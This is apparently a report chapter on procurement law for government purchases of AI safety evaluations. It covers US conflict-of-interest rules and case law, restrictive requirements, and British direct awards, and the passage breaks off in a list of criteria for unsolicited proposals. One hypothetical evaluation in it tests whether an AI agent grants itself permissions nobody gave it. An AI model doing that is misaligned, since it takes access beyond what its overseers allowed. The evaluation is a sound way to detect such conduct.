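The rule on firms that draft requirements is in FAR 9.505-2, which the overhaul has hardly changed. Schwabe's *Part 9—Contractor Qualifications* (2025) compares the old and new texts, and the main change to subpart 9.5 is from "shall" to "must". The subpart also applies to non-profits, including those that the government created or funds. This matters for AI evaluation because several evaluators are non-profits.

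#### Complete specifications for existing products

Paragraph (a) deals with complete specifications for "nondevelopmental items", which are roughly products that already exist. A contractor that prepares and furnishes such a specification for a competitive purchase may not supply the product as the main contractor or a subcontractor. The bar lasts for a reasonable period that covers at least the whole first production contract. For example, an agency that paid a firm to specify an off-the-shelf cyber range could not then buy the range from that firm.

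#### Work statements for systems and services

Paragraph (b) covers systems and services, so it will apply to most purchases of AI evaluations. It is also broader, because it covers contractors that helped prepare the work statement without writing a complete specification. They may not supply the system, its major components or the services. The FAR's reason is that a contractor who helps with a work statement might often be able to favour its own products or abilities. Agencies should therefore normally write their own work statements.

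#### Material that leads to a work statement

The same bar applies to a contractor that provides material "leading directly, predictably, and without delay" to a work statement. Without this clause, an agency could avoid the rule by commissioning a study and copying from it.

The FAR does not define "directly," "predictably" or "without delay." On a natural reading, material leads directly to a work statement if officials adopt its content without much independent thought. It does so predictably if both sides could foresee a competition that would use it, and without delay if that competition follows soon. All three must be true, so a firm should not lose its eligibility because officials happened to reuse its five-year-old report.

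In one of the FAR's examples, a company defines the performance characteristics that an agency will require of rocket fuels. The company has not developed the fuels, and both parties know from the start that the agency will use these characteristics to choose a supplier by competition. The company is barred from the supply contract. In another example, a company prepares a training plan for an agency's scientific staff and suggests a curriculum, which the agency endorses and includes in its call for bids. That company is barred from running the training. In both examples, the firm wrote the standard that bidders had to meet, which is close to what Calder did when it recommended a threshold.

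#### How long the bar lasts

Paragraph (b) does not specify how long the restriction lasts. Elsewhere in subpart 9.5, the FAR limits any such restriction to a fixed, reasonable term that must end on a specific date or when an identifiable event occurs. The restriction might end with the award of the first production contract that uses the firm's work statement. For a firm that directed the engineering of a whole system, it might last for the system's entire life.

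For an AI test, the restriction should probably last until the end of the first contract that uses the firm's draft. If it ended at the award, the firm could join the winner as a subcontractor the next day and share in the work it had specified. Paragraph (a) prevents this for existing products, but for services the contracting officer has to write the protection into the contract. The officer must also disclose the proposed restriction in the call for bids for the advisory work, so Calder would know before advising on thresholds that it might be giving up the next contract.

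#### Waiver

An agency can waive any of these rules if applying them would not be in the government's interest, so it could do this for an evaluator that no one else can replace. The waiver request must be in writing and explain the extent of the conflict. The agency head can delegate the decision, but not below the head of the contracting activity, a senior official responsible for an organisation's purchasing.

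A waiver does not always end the dispute. In the DSFG case from the previous section, the Education Department issued a new waiver after GAO sustained the protest, and GAO had to consider the matter again, according to excerpts in Wifcon's *Organizational and Consultant Conflict of Interest*.

### An exclusion that GAO upheld

The Army excluded Lucent from a competition to supply emergency radios in Iraq, and GAO's *Lucent Technologies World Services Inc* (2005) found the decision reasonable. Lucent was already designing a national communications network for Iraq's emergency services. It compared three radio technologies for the Army and recommended one, TETRA. The Army accepted the recommendation and told Lucent to prepare documents for buying the radios. Lucent delivered a technical specification in July 2004.

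The Army did not use Lucent's July specification at first. In October an official issued a call for bids using specifications he had found on the agency's computer network, and a British manufacturer, Sepura, asked whether the purchase was restricted to Motorola's design. The Army suspended the competition and asked Lucent to help answer such questions. Lucent refused because it intended to bid. The official then obtained Lucent's specification from colleagues, removed details that favoured particular suppliers, and issued it as the new requirement on 4 November. The contracting officer excluded Lucent the next day. Sepura won the contract, which RCR Wireless' *GAO rejects Lucent protest over Iraq wireless contract* put at $50 million.

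Lucent made several arguments that an AI evaluator in the same position would probably repeat. It said its specification was not "complete" because it had worked on it with the Army, which later changed it. GAO considered a specification complete if it was necessary and sufficient to inform the call for bids. The Army's version was nearly identical to Lucent's, with minor changes to about 16 items across many pages. Army officials had followed Lucent's progress and commented on drafts, but GAO did not think this amounted to supervising and controlling the work.

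Lucent also said that it could not benefit, because it neither made the radios nor sold them commercially. GAO replied that the contracting officer needs hard facts to show that a conflict exists, but not to show what effect it had. GAO found a conflict because Lucent had written the specification and had known its contents for months before anyone else.

Lucent's best argument was that commercial radios are not "nondevelopmental items" under the FAR's definition, part of which refers to products used exclusively by governments. GAO acknowledged that the officer might have relied on the wrong paragraph but upheld the exclusion, because contracting officers have broad authority to deal with conflicts that no specific rule describes. A firm that finds a gap in the wording of section 9.505-2 may therefore still be excluded.

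The case counts against the strict approach in two ways. The requirement the Army wrote without Lucent's help had looked like a description of a Motorola radio, so officials who write their own work statements do not always produce neutral ones. Lucent also stopped advising the Army as soon as doing so threatened its eligibility. If the few laboratories able to design an uplift study all did the same, an agency might run a fair competition but end up buying a badly designed test.

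### An allegation that failed

The Snell protest failed partly because the losing bidder only suspected that its rival had helped to write the work statement. Courts have also overturned a GAO recommendation for lack of hard facts. In 2009 the Army chose Turner Construction to build a hospital at Fort Benning in Georgia. A subsidiary of the engineering group AECOM had helped the Army prepare the project, and AECOM had been in talks to buy an architecture firm on Turner's team. Losing bidders said that this had given Turner's team inside information and influence over the ground rules. The contracting officer investigated and found no significant conflict, but GAO disagreed and recommended that the Army drop Turner. The Court of Federal Claims ordered the Army to restore the contract, and the Federal Circuit agreed in 2011 because GAO had not cited hard facts that justified overriding the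 officer.

The Lucent and Turner cases came out differently partly because Lucent itself wrote the specification, while Turner's connection was through a subcontractor's possible future owner. In both cases, the contracting officer's decision stood. In Aetna, the agency lost because its lawyer had accepted the companies' account without making his own inquiries. A NIST officer who investigates carefully will thus have considerable freedom to exclude or admit an evaluator, and a rival's best argument will usually be that the investigation was poor.

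### The exceptions

Section 9.505-2 has five exceptions, but some apply only to existing products and others only to systems and services.

| Exception | Existing products, paragraph (a) | Systems and services, paragraph (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Sole source | No | Yes |
| Development and design work | Yes | Yes |
| More than one contractor prepared the work statement | No | Yes |
| Industry representatives under government control | Yes | No |
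| Data on the firm's own product, supplied at the government's request | Yes | No |

The **sole source** exception lets a firm supply what it specified if it is the only supplier, because there is no competition for its advice to distort. The agency still has to justify buying without competition, and it should ask whether other firms could supply the test if it were described differently.

The exception for **more than one contractor** is the easiest for an agency to arrange deliberately. NIST already has agreements with five organisations for chemical and biological evaluations, and could pay two of them to comment on the next work statement. Each would have a reason to object to terms that suited the other. But the wording requires only that more than one contractor was "involved", without specifying how much each must contribute. If one firm wrote the document and another corrected its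 spelling, the exception would apply on a literal reading, but the risk of bias would remain. Two contributors might also share a bias, as when two firms that write question sets both recommend question sets, at the expense of a laboratory that runs uplift studies.

The exception for industry representatives covers firms that help an agency prepare or refine specifications on behalf of their industry, provided that officials supervise and control the work. Lucent's experience shows that officials do not control the work just by reading drafts and sending comments. In the FAR's example, two machinery companies represent a trade institute, and both may still supply the product. NIST's public drafts on evaluation methods are similar in that many firms contribute and officials decide. But the exception applies only to existing products, so an evaluator selling services would have to show that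 several contractors were involved or argue that its comments did not lead directly to a work statement.

The exception for **data supplied at the government's request** covers a firm that describes a product it already provides, even if the agency pays for the description. A company could give NIST the technical details of its cyber range and still sell the range. The exception would be less likely to apply if the company also explained which features every bidder's range should have.

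### Is building an AI evaluation "development" work?

The exception for development and design is the most important one for AI evaluation, because nearly every evaluator can argue that it builds something. The reasoning behind the exception comes from the same passage that GAO cites in favour of incumbents. Agencies normally hire the firms that have done the most advanced work in a field, and those firms naturally design around what they already know. They can then start production earlier and with more knowledge, which benefits the government.

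This reasoning applies fairly well to a test. If Calder builds a question set and the agency later wants someone to run it on thirty models, Calder has the same kind of head start as a firm that developed equipment and now wants to manufacture it. In one FAR example, a company that develops new electronic equipment and prepares specifications as a result may supply the equipment. Calder could likewise write the instructions for using its test and bid to run it.

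The exception does not cover every kind of advice. The rocket fuel company could not supply the fuels because it had defined what they should do without developing them. Lucent also claimed the exception, but GAO found it irrelevant to the conflict at issue. Lucent had designed the network and, by its own account, did not make the radios. An evaluator that writes a threat model but no test is in much the same position as the rocket fuel company if the agency turns the threat model into a work statement for a test, because the evaluator has then specified something it did not develop.

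Calder's threshold is a borderline case. Calder set it by comparing models with virologists on its own 300 questions, so it could argue that the threshold is part of the test, as a pass mark is part of an exam. The wording helps Calder, because the contractor need only have "participated" in the development and design. However, the agency uses the threshold to decide which models are a concern, and it could apply the same standard to anyone's test. Calder's argument would probably be enough if the second contract only involved running the original questions. But that contract also pays the winner to replace the easy questions, and the threshold will then apply to questions that do not yet exist.

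Hardware development eventually ends and production begins, but AI tests wear out so quickly that an evaluator is almost always redesigning them. If each redesign counted as development, the exception could exempt the original builder indefinitely. A contracting officer could reasonably limit the exception to the test that the firm actually built. Calder could then keep running and repairing its question set, but the exception would not protect it if it also drafted the requirement for a new uplift study.

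Even where the exception applies, it removes only the objection that Calder wrote the requirement. It would not remove the concern about Orrin, because a developer of tests can still have impaired objectivity.

### The 2022 Act and the stalled rewrite

Subpart 9.5 does not name or define Aetna's three kinds of conflict, so officers have to learn them from case law. The Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act, which became law on 27 December 2022, required the FAR Council to add definitions of the three kinds, examples of relationships that cause conflicts, and standard contract clauses that agencies could adapt. It also required agencies to update their own procedures.

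The council proposed new conflict rules in 2011 and withdrew them ten years later, according to the Federal Register's *Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition* (2025). That document contains a new proposal, dated 15 January 2025, that would move the subject from Part 9 of the FAR to Part 3, among the rules on business ethics.

The proposed definition of biased ground rules covers a firm that "has or may have materially influenced" the requirement, scoring criteria or other selection procedures for another government contract. Material influence need not be direct, predictable or quick, which makes the definition broader than the present rule. But it is also narrower in a way that matters for AI evaluation, because the firm must have had the influence "as part of its performance of a Government contract". Advice given without a contract would fall outside the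 definition, however influential it was.

The proposal would write the case law on incumbents into the regulation. A firm may have a "natural advantage" from previous work or from developing a product without having a conflict of interest. An officer should not disqualify a firm based on innuendo or because it could theoretically act in bad faith.

A limit on future contracting would become a standard clause. It would let a firm do the current work but bar the firm and its affiliates from specified later contracts until a stated date or event. Existing rules provide for such limits, but contracting officers have to write their own wording.

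The proposal would also let an officer accept the risk from impaired objectivity if the expected benefit of hiring the firm outweighs it and the agency can manage the remaining risk. The officer could not accept the risk of an unfair competitive advantage, from biased ground rules or unequal access, without a waiver. Agencies could therefore tolerate Calder's work for Orrin more easily than its part in setting the threshold. Calder's client list might still receive closer scrutiny than it does now. In one proposed example, a contractor advises a regulator while working for a company the regulator oversees. In another, a contractor helps an agency implement a law while helping industry comply with it.

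The proposed rules would apply to basic ordering agreements like those NIST signed with its five evaluators, and the contracting officer would have to consider conflicts again with each order. That would matter because an evaluator could advise on one order and then compete for the next. The proposal exempts commercial products but not commercial services.

None of this is in force, and the overhaul of the FAR left it out. Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* notes that the council promised a policy on the subject later, and the official list of pending rules in the Federal Register (2025) still included the case that September. The Commerce Department's version, set out in Bradley (2025), *Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Class Deviation for FAR Parts 1 through 53*, names the 2022 Act among the statutes that the new Part 9 retains, yet states that the new Part 3 does not implement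 the rule the Act required.

The council has not fully explained the delay. One likely reason is that the overhaul is meant to remove text that statutes do not require, while the conflict rule would add a long subpart, two new notices for bidders and three contract clauses. The rule also appeared five days before a change of president. The Act still requires revised rules, so the council cannot drop the subject.

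The proposal of 18 September 2026 for Part 9 makes no substantive change to subpart 9.5, although it was an obvious opportunity to make one and the council has put other pending changes into the overhaul. If the proposal becomes final as it stands, the old drafting rule and its exceptions will carry over into the permanent FAR, and the three kinds of conflict will still be a matter of case law.

### Four hard cases

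**Answering a market survey** should not normally disqualify an evaluator. When NIST asked firms in 2024 what it should consider in its minimum specifications, it was collecting sellers' views, not paying for neutral advice. Several firms could reply, and officials still had to write the requirement. A reply also falls outside the proposed definition of biased ground rules, because the firm is not performing a contract.

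The present rule leaves slightly more room for doubt. A firm that already has a contract could count as a "contractor" when it replies, and its reply could be material that leads directly to a work statement. Suppose only Calder responds, and the agency copies two pages of its reply. The officer might then exclude Calder on the general authority that GAO recognised in Lucent. The officer could avoid this by rewriting the text and publishing it as a draft for Rusk and others to criticise.

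**Publishing a benchmark that the agency later adopts** is also unlikely to disqualify a firm that did the work independently. The firm was not advising the government and could not have predicted the purchase. The FAR accepts the advantage a firm gains from doing advanced work in its field, even when the government paid for that work. Disqualification becomes more likely if the agency hires the firm to write the rules for using the benchmark and then holds a competition for a contract to apply them, because the firm has helped prepare a work statement.

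Research partnerships fall between these situations. A firm in Scale AI's position, with no procurement contract, could argue that it was not a "contractor" under the drafting rule, and the proposed definition would strengthen that argument. This looks like a gap, because a partner that works with an agency's scientists every week may influence the next requirement more than a paid consultant who writes one report. An officer could still use the general authority to deal with conflicts, but would have no specific rule to cite.

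**Running the workshop that sets risk thresholds** is the case most likely to lead to exclusion. A contractor chooses the participants, steers the discussion, writes up the result and gives it to an agency that plans to buy a test. This is very close to the FAR's training example, in which the agency endorsed a contractor's proposal and put it into the call for bids. Having 30 outside experts attend would not help much, because the exception requires that more than one *contractor* helped prepare the work statement. Having officials present would not help either, because the exception for supervised work applies only to existing products.

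The timing of the competition matters more. If an American agency bought workshops, thresholds and evaluation tools together, as the European Commission did, a firm that had not written the terms could bid for the whole package, and the drafting rule would not stop it from building the tools. A conflict would arise at the next competition if that competition used the firm's thresholds. If the agency bought the workshops separately, more firms would have a chance to build the tools, but the workshop contractor could not bid to build them. European law on prior involvement starts from a different presumption.

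**Seconding a researcher** to the agency can be harmless or very serious, depending on what the researcher does there. Suppose Calder lends the agency a virologist for a year and keeps paying her salary. If she runs tests and never discusses future purchases, Calder gains mainly experience, although what she sees may also give it unequal access to information. If she drafts part of the next work statement, an officer could easily conclude that Calder assisted in preparing it, because she is still Calder's employee.

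She may also be breaking a criminal law. According to Bradley's memorandum, the new Part 3 retains the statute on acts affecting a personal financial interest. That statute generally forbids federal officials, and many people on loan to the government, from taking part in decisions that affect their employer's finances. A researcher who is still on Calder's staff should therefore keep out of any purchase for which Calder might bid.

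The risk continues after she returns. One proposed example of biased ground rules is a contractor that employs a former government employee who helped develop the requirement for the product or service it provides. A secondee may not strictly be a government employee, but the concern is the same. An agency that needs outside scientists can reduce the risk by recording which purchases each of them worked on, so that an officer can later use those records to decide whether Calder may bid.

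## Requirements only one supplier can meet

The drafting rule depends on who influenced a requirement, but American law also limits how narrow a requirement may be, whoever wrote it. Calder could shape a requirement that is still open to everyone by recommending a threshold that any competent laboratory can report against. Officials who have never spoken to an evaluator could require every bidder to have tested three unreleased models for a national government. Calder may be the only firm that has, even though nobody wrote the term to suit it. The Army's first radio specification for Iraq, written without Lucent's help, had a similar flaw.

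Excluding Calder would not help in that case, because the agency would have no bidders. It has to either widen the term or accept that there is only one supplier and justify a direct award, a contract given without competition.

### The American test

A term in a federal solicitation is unduly restrictive if it limits competition more than the agency's actual needs require. If a firm protests, the agency must show that the term is reasonably necessary, and GAO checks whether its explanation is rational and can "withstand logical scrutiny". A firm alleging a conflict of interest, by contrast, has to find hard facts in files that others hold. Rusk might therefore do better to challenge the terms than to allege that Calder has a conflict, if it does so before the bid deadline.

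Agencies still have wide discretion to decide what they need. Their discretion is greater when a purchase concerns national defence or human safety, according to a GAO decision excerpted in Wifcon's *FAR 11.002 (a) (1)*. An agency buying tests of whether an AI model gives help with dangerous pathogens could reasonably say that human safety is at stake, but it would still have to justify each restrictive term.

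#### Experience criteria that survived

The Navy wanted a company to fly jets that imitate enemy aircraft, so that crews could practise against electronic attack. The contract was worth about $200 million, and corporate experience was the most important factor in scoring bids. The Navy would rate a past contract "very relevant" only if it was worth at least $25 million and involved both military jet flights far out over the sea and electronic warfare work. A past contract worth $1.8 million could be rated "somewhat relevant".

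The protester in GAO's *Flight Support, Inc* (2019) argued that only the incumbents could earn the higher rating, so the competition was really a direct award. GAO denied the protest. It said it would not object to criteria that gave incumbents "possibly even a dispositive advantage", because a firm with a good record on the same work lowers the risk of failure. Flight Support could still bid, and it did not need the higher rating to win.

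The Navy also refused to count the experience of individual employees. It said that few people were qualified for the work, so requiring bidders to have them on staff would limit competition, and that a company's record predicts performance better than its employees' records do. Flight Support offered no real rebuttal. The same rule would hurt a new AI evaluator founded by scientists from an established one, but the new company might have a stronger argument against it. If tests become outdated within a year or two, the people who designed the last good test may be more likely to design the next one than their former employer is.

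Later protests have had the same result. PubKGroup describes one in which the protester argued that a $40 million threshold for past contracts gave the incumbent an almost decisive advantage. GAO found the threshold acceptable because bidders without a contract that large could still compete.

Criteria can also favour an incumbent by requiring something it already owns. US Customs and Border Protection wanted temporary detention facilities and required the winner to set up an encampment during construction, which the incumbent already had. LaChance, in *Active Deployment Systems, LLC*, reports that GAO treated this as a natural advantage because nothing indicated preferential treatment. An AI evaluator with a secure computer room already approved for classified work would be in the same position if the next contract required such a room.

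#### Experience criteria that failed

The protest in GAO's *Wilson 5 Service Company, Inc* (2024) succeeded, although the protester was an incumbent. Wilson 5 maintained federal buildings at four places in Georgia for the General Services Administration (GSA). GSA wanted one contractor for 17 locations and proposed to mark bidders down if their past projects did not cover several buildings under a single contract, or if no two buildings in a project were at least 200 miles apart. Wilson 5 had run several sites at once, but under separate contracts, and its sites were 196 miles apart.

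GSA said that experience managing scattered buildings under one contract reduced the risk of failure. GAO found no analysis in the record to support this, and could not see why the same work should count for less when done under several contracts. GSA chose 200 miles because seven of the 17 buildings were farther than that from Savannah, but it could not explain why a gap of 196 miles should count against a bidder. GAO recommended that GSA remove both terms and pay Wilson 5's protest costs.

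Wilson 5 could still have bid, just as Flight Support could. GSA had originally made the experience compulsory but softened that wording during the protest. The cases differed mostly in the agencies' explanations. The Navy had checked the market and set its lower threshold just under the value of recent orders, whereas GSA's own figures undermined its number.

GAO has also upheld a protest by a company called AES against a call for bids that counted experience gained as a main contractor or joint venture member but not as a subcontractor. This matters for AI evaluation because a small group of biologists may have done most of its government work under a larger firm's contract.

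Agencies sometimes loosen a requirement before GAO rules on a protest. In early 2026 the firm SPARC protested a Navy requirement that bidders show past contracts on which they had managed at least ten employees of a certain class at once. GAO dismissed the protest after the Navy promised to reconsider, and the Navy cut the number to five.

#### Applying the test to AI evaluations

The requirement to have worked on three unreleased models for a national government would probably be vulnerable to challenge if it were a condition of bidding. The agency would have to explain why three models are necessary and why similar work for an AI developer would not do. Flight Support suggests that the term would survive if the experience only earned a higher score and the agency had a sensible reason for it.

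The minimum of 200 participants in an uplift study, from the example in the first section, is easier to defend because the agency could publish a calculation showing that a smaller study would probably miss a realistic effect. A laboratory that can recruit 190 people might still ask why 190 is too few, as Wilson 5 did with its 196 miles. The agency could answer with a good calculation, but not by repeating an adviser's opinion.

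Confidentiality agreements can make it hard for a bidder to prove its experience. The National Institutes of Health once required bidders to name their past customers, and Tata American, a technology company, objected that many of its commercial contracts forbade this. According to PubKGroup, GAO accepted the agency's explanation that it needed to check that the claimed experience was genuine. An evaluator that has promised an AI developer not to reveal their work together could lose credit for its most relevant experience. An agency can avoid this by letting the developer confirm the work privately.

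An agency might also require bidders to already have access to a developer's unreleased model. The closest precedent is a Navy contract to overhaul General Electric engines, for which bidders needed the maker's technical data and special tools. SmallGovCon's *Proprietary Information Proper Basis for Restricted Solicitation Terms* describes how a competitor, Chromalloy, protested that the Navy had rights in the data and could share it, but the restriction stood. A similar requirement for AI models would be harder to justify if the agency had its own testing agreement with the developer and could arrange access for whichever bidder won.

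### Legal grounds for a direct award

An agency that concludes only one firm can meet its requirements needs a legal ground for not holding a competition. The American, British and European rules are based on similar ideas but differ in the details.

| | US civilian agencies | UK since February 2025 | EU institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single supplier | Only one responsible source, and no other type of service will satisfy the agency | No competition for technical reasons, and no reasonable alternative | No competition for technical reasons, no reasonable alternative, and no artificial narrowing of the requirement |
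| More work for an existing supplier | Continued development or production of a major system or highly specialised equipment | A change would cause disproportionate technical difficulties, or the buyer announced the repeat in the original competition | The buyer announced the repeat in the original competition |
| Main public notice | Written justification, normally within 14 days after the award | Transparency notice before the award | Award notice after signature |
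| Where a rival can object | GAO or the Court of Federal Claims | High Court, for English cases | General Court |

#### United States

The current American rules, in Part 6 of the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul*, make it easier for the Defense Department than for NIST to justify giving repeat work to the same supplier. The Defense Department, NASA and the Coast Guard may treat "highly specialized services" as available from one source if changing suppliers would duplicate substantial costs or cause unacceptable delay. Other agencies may do so only for major systems and highly specialized equipment, and running a test on new models is hard to describe as either. NIST could still argue that only one firm can do the work, but the cost of starting again would not be enough by itself.

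Part 6 has other grounds for limiting competition that could apply to AI evaluation. An agency may choose a particular non-profit or university to establish or maintain an essential research capability. It may also limit competition if disclosing its needs would compromise national security, but it must still approach as many sources as practicable. Finally, it may make a direct award after an unsolicited proposal for research that is unique and innovative.

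An agency may not use its own lack of planning to justify a direct award. However, GAO has allowed short "bridge" contracts that keep an incumbent working until the next competition ends. In May 2018, it accepted the Air Force's view that only the incumbent could provide the services during the gap.

The written justification must explain what makes the contractor uniquely qualified, describe the market research, and list any other firms that expressed written interest. It must also describe any steps the agency may take to remove barriers to competition before the next purchase. The agency must publish it for at least 30 days unless that would create a security risk. A contracting officer can approve the justification alone up to $900,000, and above that the agency's advocate for competition must also sign. Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) explains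 that the proposed permanent rules would raise the officer's limit to $10 million for the Defense Department, NASA and the Coast Guard, and leave it at $900,000 elsewhere. For purchases of AI tests between those amounts, the Defense Department could then avoid the second signature that NIST would still need.

#### United Kingdom

Until February 2025, British ministries followed 2015 regulations that copied an EU directive. The Procurement Act 2023 then replaced those regulations for new purchases. In *Module 3 procurement procedures*, the government describes the Act's grounds for direct award as "broadly similar" to the old ones.

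The new Act drops a condition that could matter for AI evaluation. Under the old regulations, a ministry could not use technical reasons to justify buying without competition if it had caused the lack of competition by artificially narrowing the requirement. EU law still has that condition, but the new Act's ground for technical reasons requires only that no reasonable alternative exists. A court could reach a similar result by asking whether a slightly broader requirement was a reasonable alternative, but a rival supplier can no longer point to an explicit rule.

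The government's *Guidance* on direct awards, updated in March 2026, gives the example of a supplier that has the know-how or tools to modify bespoke equipment. An existing supplier can also get extra work if a replacement would be incompatible with what the buyer has. These examples fit hardware better than testing services. The ground for direct award that covers prototypes, including a novel service developed at the buyer's request, better suits a new kind of AI test. It covers only the early stages, so it could apply to designing a test but not to running it for years.

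A buyer can use the repeat services ground for a direct award only if it competed the original contract, announced then that it might make further direct awards, and makes the new award within about five years. This prevents a supplier that got its first contract without competition from winning its next one on this ground. The ground is also unavailable for orders under framework agreements, according to the government's *Using your procurement as an enabler for future direct awards*.

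The ministry must publish a transparency notice that names the ground and explains why it applies. In most cases it must later publish an award notice and wait eight working days before signing. A rival must start any claim within 30 days of when it knew, or should have known, about the award. The ministry may withhold information to protect national security, but it must normally disclose that it has done so.

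#### The limits of objecting

In all three systems, the ordinary procurement challenge is for firms with a commercial interest in the work. In England, critics who merely distrust the choice of evaluator may be able to ask the High Court for judicial review of the ministry's decision. In 2021 the court accepted that the Good Law Project, a campaign group, could challenge a direct award to the research company Public First, but it refused the group standing in some later cases. Even a firm that wants the work may have no right to an invitation. GSA later bought building maintenance in Nebraska without asking Wilson 5 for a price, and GAO denied the company's protest because GSA had followed the overhauled rules. A small evaluator may also hesitate to sue one of the few governments that buy its services.

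### Three awards in Britain

DSIT has published notices for three direct awards on subjects close to the AI Security Institute's work. The reasons stated in the notices range in length from a single phrase to several paragraphs.

#### Turing Innovations

DSIT's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* (2024) is the notice for a contract with Turing Innovations, a subsidiary of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The contract is dated 12 March 2024 and worth £160,750.23. DSIT did not mention the AI Security Institute in the notice, but human red-teaming of AI models is the kind of work the AI Security Institute does.

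DSIT's only explanation was that Turing Innovations alone could supply the services "owing to technical reasons", which restates the legal ground without supporting it. A reader cannot tell whether the company had unique staff, tools or access to a model, and the notice gives no description of the work beyond its title. DSIT also marked the purchase as outside the scope of the regulations while relying on an exception within them, though this may just be due to how it filled in the form.

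An American agency would have had to give more justification. PubKGroup's *Agency Failed to Properly Justify Solicitation’s Brand-Name Restriction* summarises a case in which the Department of Agriculture would accept only Microsoft products. GAO sustained the protest because the department had explained why it needed Microsoft's products but not why other products would not meet its needs. DSIT's notice explains neither, although the ministry may have a fuller explanation on file.

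Some outside evidence suggests that other organisations could do such work. By August 2025, NIST had found five suppliers for its chemical and biological evaluation programme, which included red-teaming. But that was 17 months later and in a larger market, so it is weak evidence of who was available in Britain in March 2024.

The contract was originally too small for a notice of this kind, and DSIT published one only after a variation increased the value. The threshold was £139,688, so the variation must have added at least £21,000. Rivals would have seen a small purchase at first, and the work already had a supplier by the time the notice showed the larger amount.

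#### Mila

On 23 April 2025, DSIT announced in *International Resource* (2025) that it intended to award Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, £720,000 for work until March 2026 on the International AI Safety Report. The report reviews research on AI risks, so DSIT was not buying an AI evaluation, but *International Resource* gives the fullest of the three justifications. The AI Security Institute provides the report's secretariat.

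DSIT relied on technical reasons and on the ground for extending or partly replacing existing services. It mainly argued that the writers had to be accountable to the report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom ministers had appointed and whom the notice calls Mila's director. DSIT said that only contracts through his own organisation could create the necessary direct link. It added that Mila had the expertise to recruit specialists and the largest concentration of academic researchers in deep learning.

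This explains why Mila was convenient, but not quite why no other supplier could do the work. Much of the contract was administrative, since the supplier had to find, employ and pay writers, designers and proofreaders. Another university could have done this under a contract that gave Bengio authority over the writers' work. DSIT's argument is stronger if the chair also needs to be close to the people he manages every day. Even then, Mila would be the only possible supplier largely because the government chose Bengio as chair. That choice was legitimate, but it shows how a decision made before a purchase begins can rule out other suppliers.

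The ground for extending existing services is harder to accept. It applies only if changing supplier would cause disproportionate technical difficulties in operation or maintenance. DSIT pointed out that Mila had helped deliver the two earlier editions, but did not identify any such difficulty.

Bengio's two roles also raise a question about conflicts of interest. Under the 2023 Act, anyone who influences a ministry's purchasing decision counts as acting for the ministry, and the ministry must prevent any conflict from giving a supplier an unfair advantage. The notice gives Bengio power over the report's final scope but contains no indication that he took part in choosing Mila. DSIT confirmed that it had prepared a conflicts assessment but did not publish its findings.

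#### SaferAI

The third contract, for the review of the Institute's risk assessment methods mentioned in the first section, went to SaferAI, a Paris organisation that works on AI risk. DSIT concluded it on 2 October 2025 for £63,542.92. The only explanation in the notice, which is titled *Justification*, is "absence of competition for technical reason".

This is the weakest of the three justifications, especially for a review of methods, which does not involve bespoke equipment or incompatible systems. Universities, risk consultancies and other AI safety groups could at least have offered to do it. DSIT could have argued that few suppliers qualified because the reviewer had to be independent of the Institute's other suppliers and know the methods used for the most capable models, but it did not.

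Other entries suggest that officials completed the form in a hurry. DSIT recorded only one tender but gave different figures for the lowest and highest offers, £63,542.92 and £64,000. It also gave quality and price a weighting of 100 each and named itself as the body that reviews complaints.

DSIT probably had no legal duty to hold a competition or justify the lack of one, because the contract was far below the £139,688 threshold. DSIT also used a form from the old system seven months after the new Act took effect, which the law firm Burges Salmon says is a common mistake. In *Procurement Act 2023*, Wisdom counted 355 notices under the old rules in the Act's first seven months, at least some of which should have followed the new ones.

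Wisdom found 1,954 transparency notices by 26 September 2025, about a fifth of all advertised purchases. Many named a legal ground but gave no reasons for relying on it. She notes that the EU's Court of Justice and the English Court of Appeal both set high standards for such notices under the old system, so a notice without reasons could be open to challenge in a larger purchase.

### The case for buying directly

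None of the three notices shows that only the chosen firm could do the work. The awards may still have been good purchases, and DSIT had several plausible reasons to avoid a competition.

The most obvious reason to buy without competition is speed. The Institute was only a few months old when DSIT hired Turing Innovations, and AI models change so fast that a test bought after a nine-month procedure, as NIST's was, may arrive too late. But urgency is a separate legal ground, and in Britain it applies only when the need is extreme and the buyer could not have foreseen it. An annual report or a planned review would not qualify, and DSIT did not claim urgency for any of the three purchases.

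Rare skills are a better defence. Few people can design a study of how experts misuse AI, and some of them already work for the Institute or for AI developers. Officials who know everyone in a small field may correctly judge that one team is best, but the law requires it to be the only one that can do the job. Where three teams could do it, British guidance suggests a middle course for urgent purchases, which is to ask a few suppliers how they would meet the need and at what price. That might take a week or two.

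Secrecy can justify a notice with little detail as well as a direct award. Describing a red-teaming project in detail could reveal which weaknesses a government is worried about. This might explain the lack of detail in the Turing Innovations notice, but DSIT did not give this reason, and the department could have described the expertise needed without describing the attacks. The same concern would be a poor reason to withhold details of a literature review or a check on methods.

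The strongest defence of the SaferAI award is that it was small. If four groups had each spent £5,000 on a bid, they would together have spent almost a third of the contract's value. Both countries' laws allow for this by exempting many small purchases from the full rules, through thresholds in Britain and simplified procedures in the United States.

However, small contracts can grow, as the one with Turing Innovations did, and they give the supplier a record of government work that may count heavily in the next competition.

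## Unsolicited proposals

An evaluator can send an agency an unsolicited proposal before the agency has decided what it needs, and if the agency accepts, the evaluator may get a contract that nobody else had a chance to bid for. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls unsolicited proposals "an overlooked and infrequently used tool" but thinks they are becoming more valuable to contractors as agencies look for speed and new ideas.

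Evaluators test models constantly, so they may notice a risk before officials do. But an evaluator that submits an unsolicited proposal can influence a purchase more than one that answers a market survey, because the agency may have had no plan to buy anything until it read the proposal. American law lets the agency buy from the proposer without a competition only in narrow circumstances, and in other cases it restricts what officials may do with the idea. The law is much less clear about the proposer's position if the agency holds a competition.

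Suppose Calder, the fictional evaluator, writes to the agency about AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Calder has used its own money to build a simulated company office, where an agent does a week of routine work and has 40 hidden opportunities to give itself permissions that nobody granted. Calder offers to expand this prototype and run it on ten models for $1.2 million. The agency has never announced that it wants such a test.

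### What counts as an unsolicited proposal

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 15.6*, a valid unsolicited proposal has to pass six tests:

1. It is innovative and unique.
2. The firm originated and developed it independently.
3. The firm prepared it without government supervision, endorsement, direction or direct involvement.
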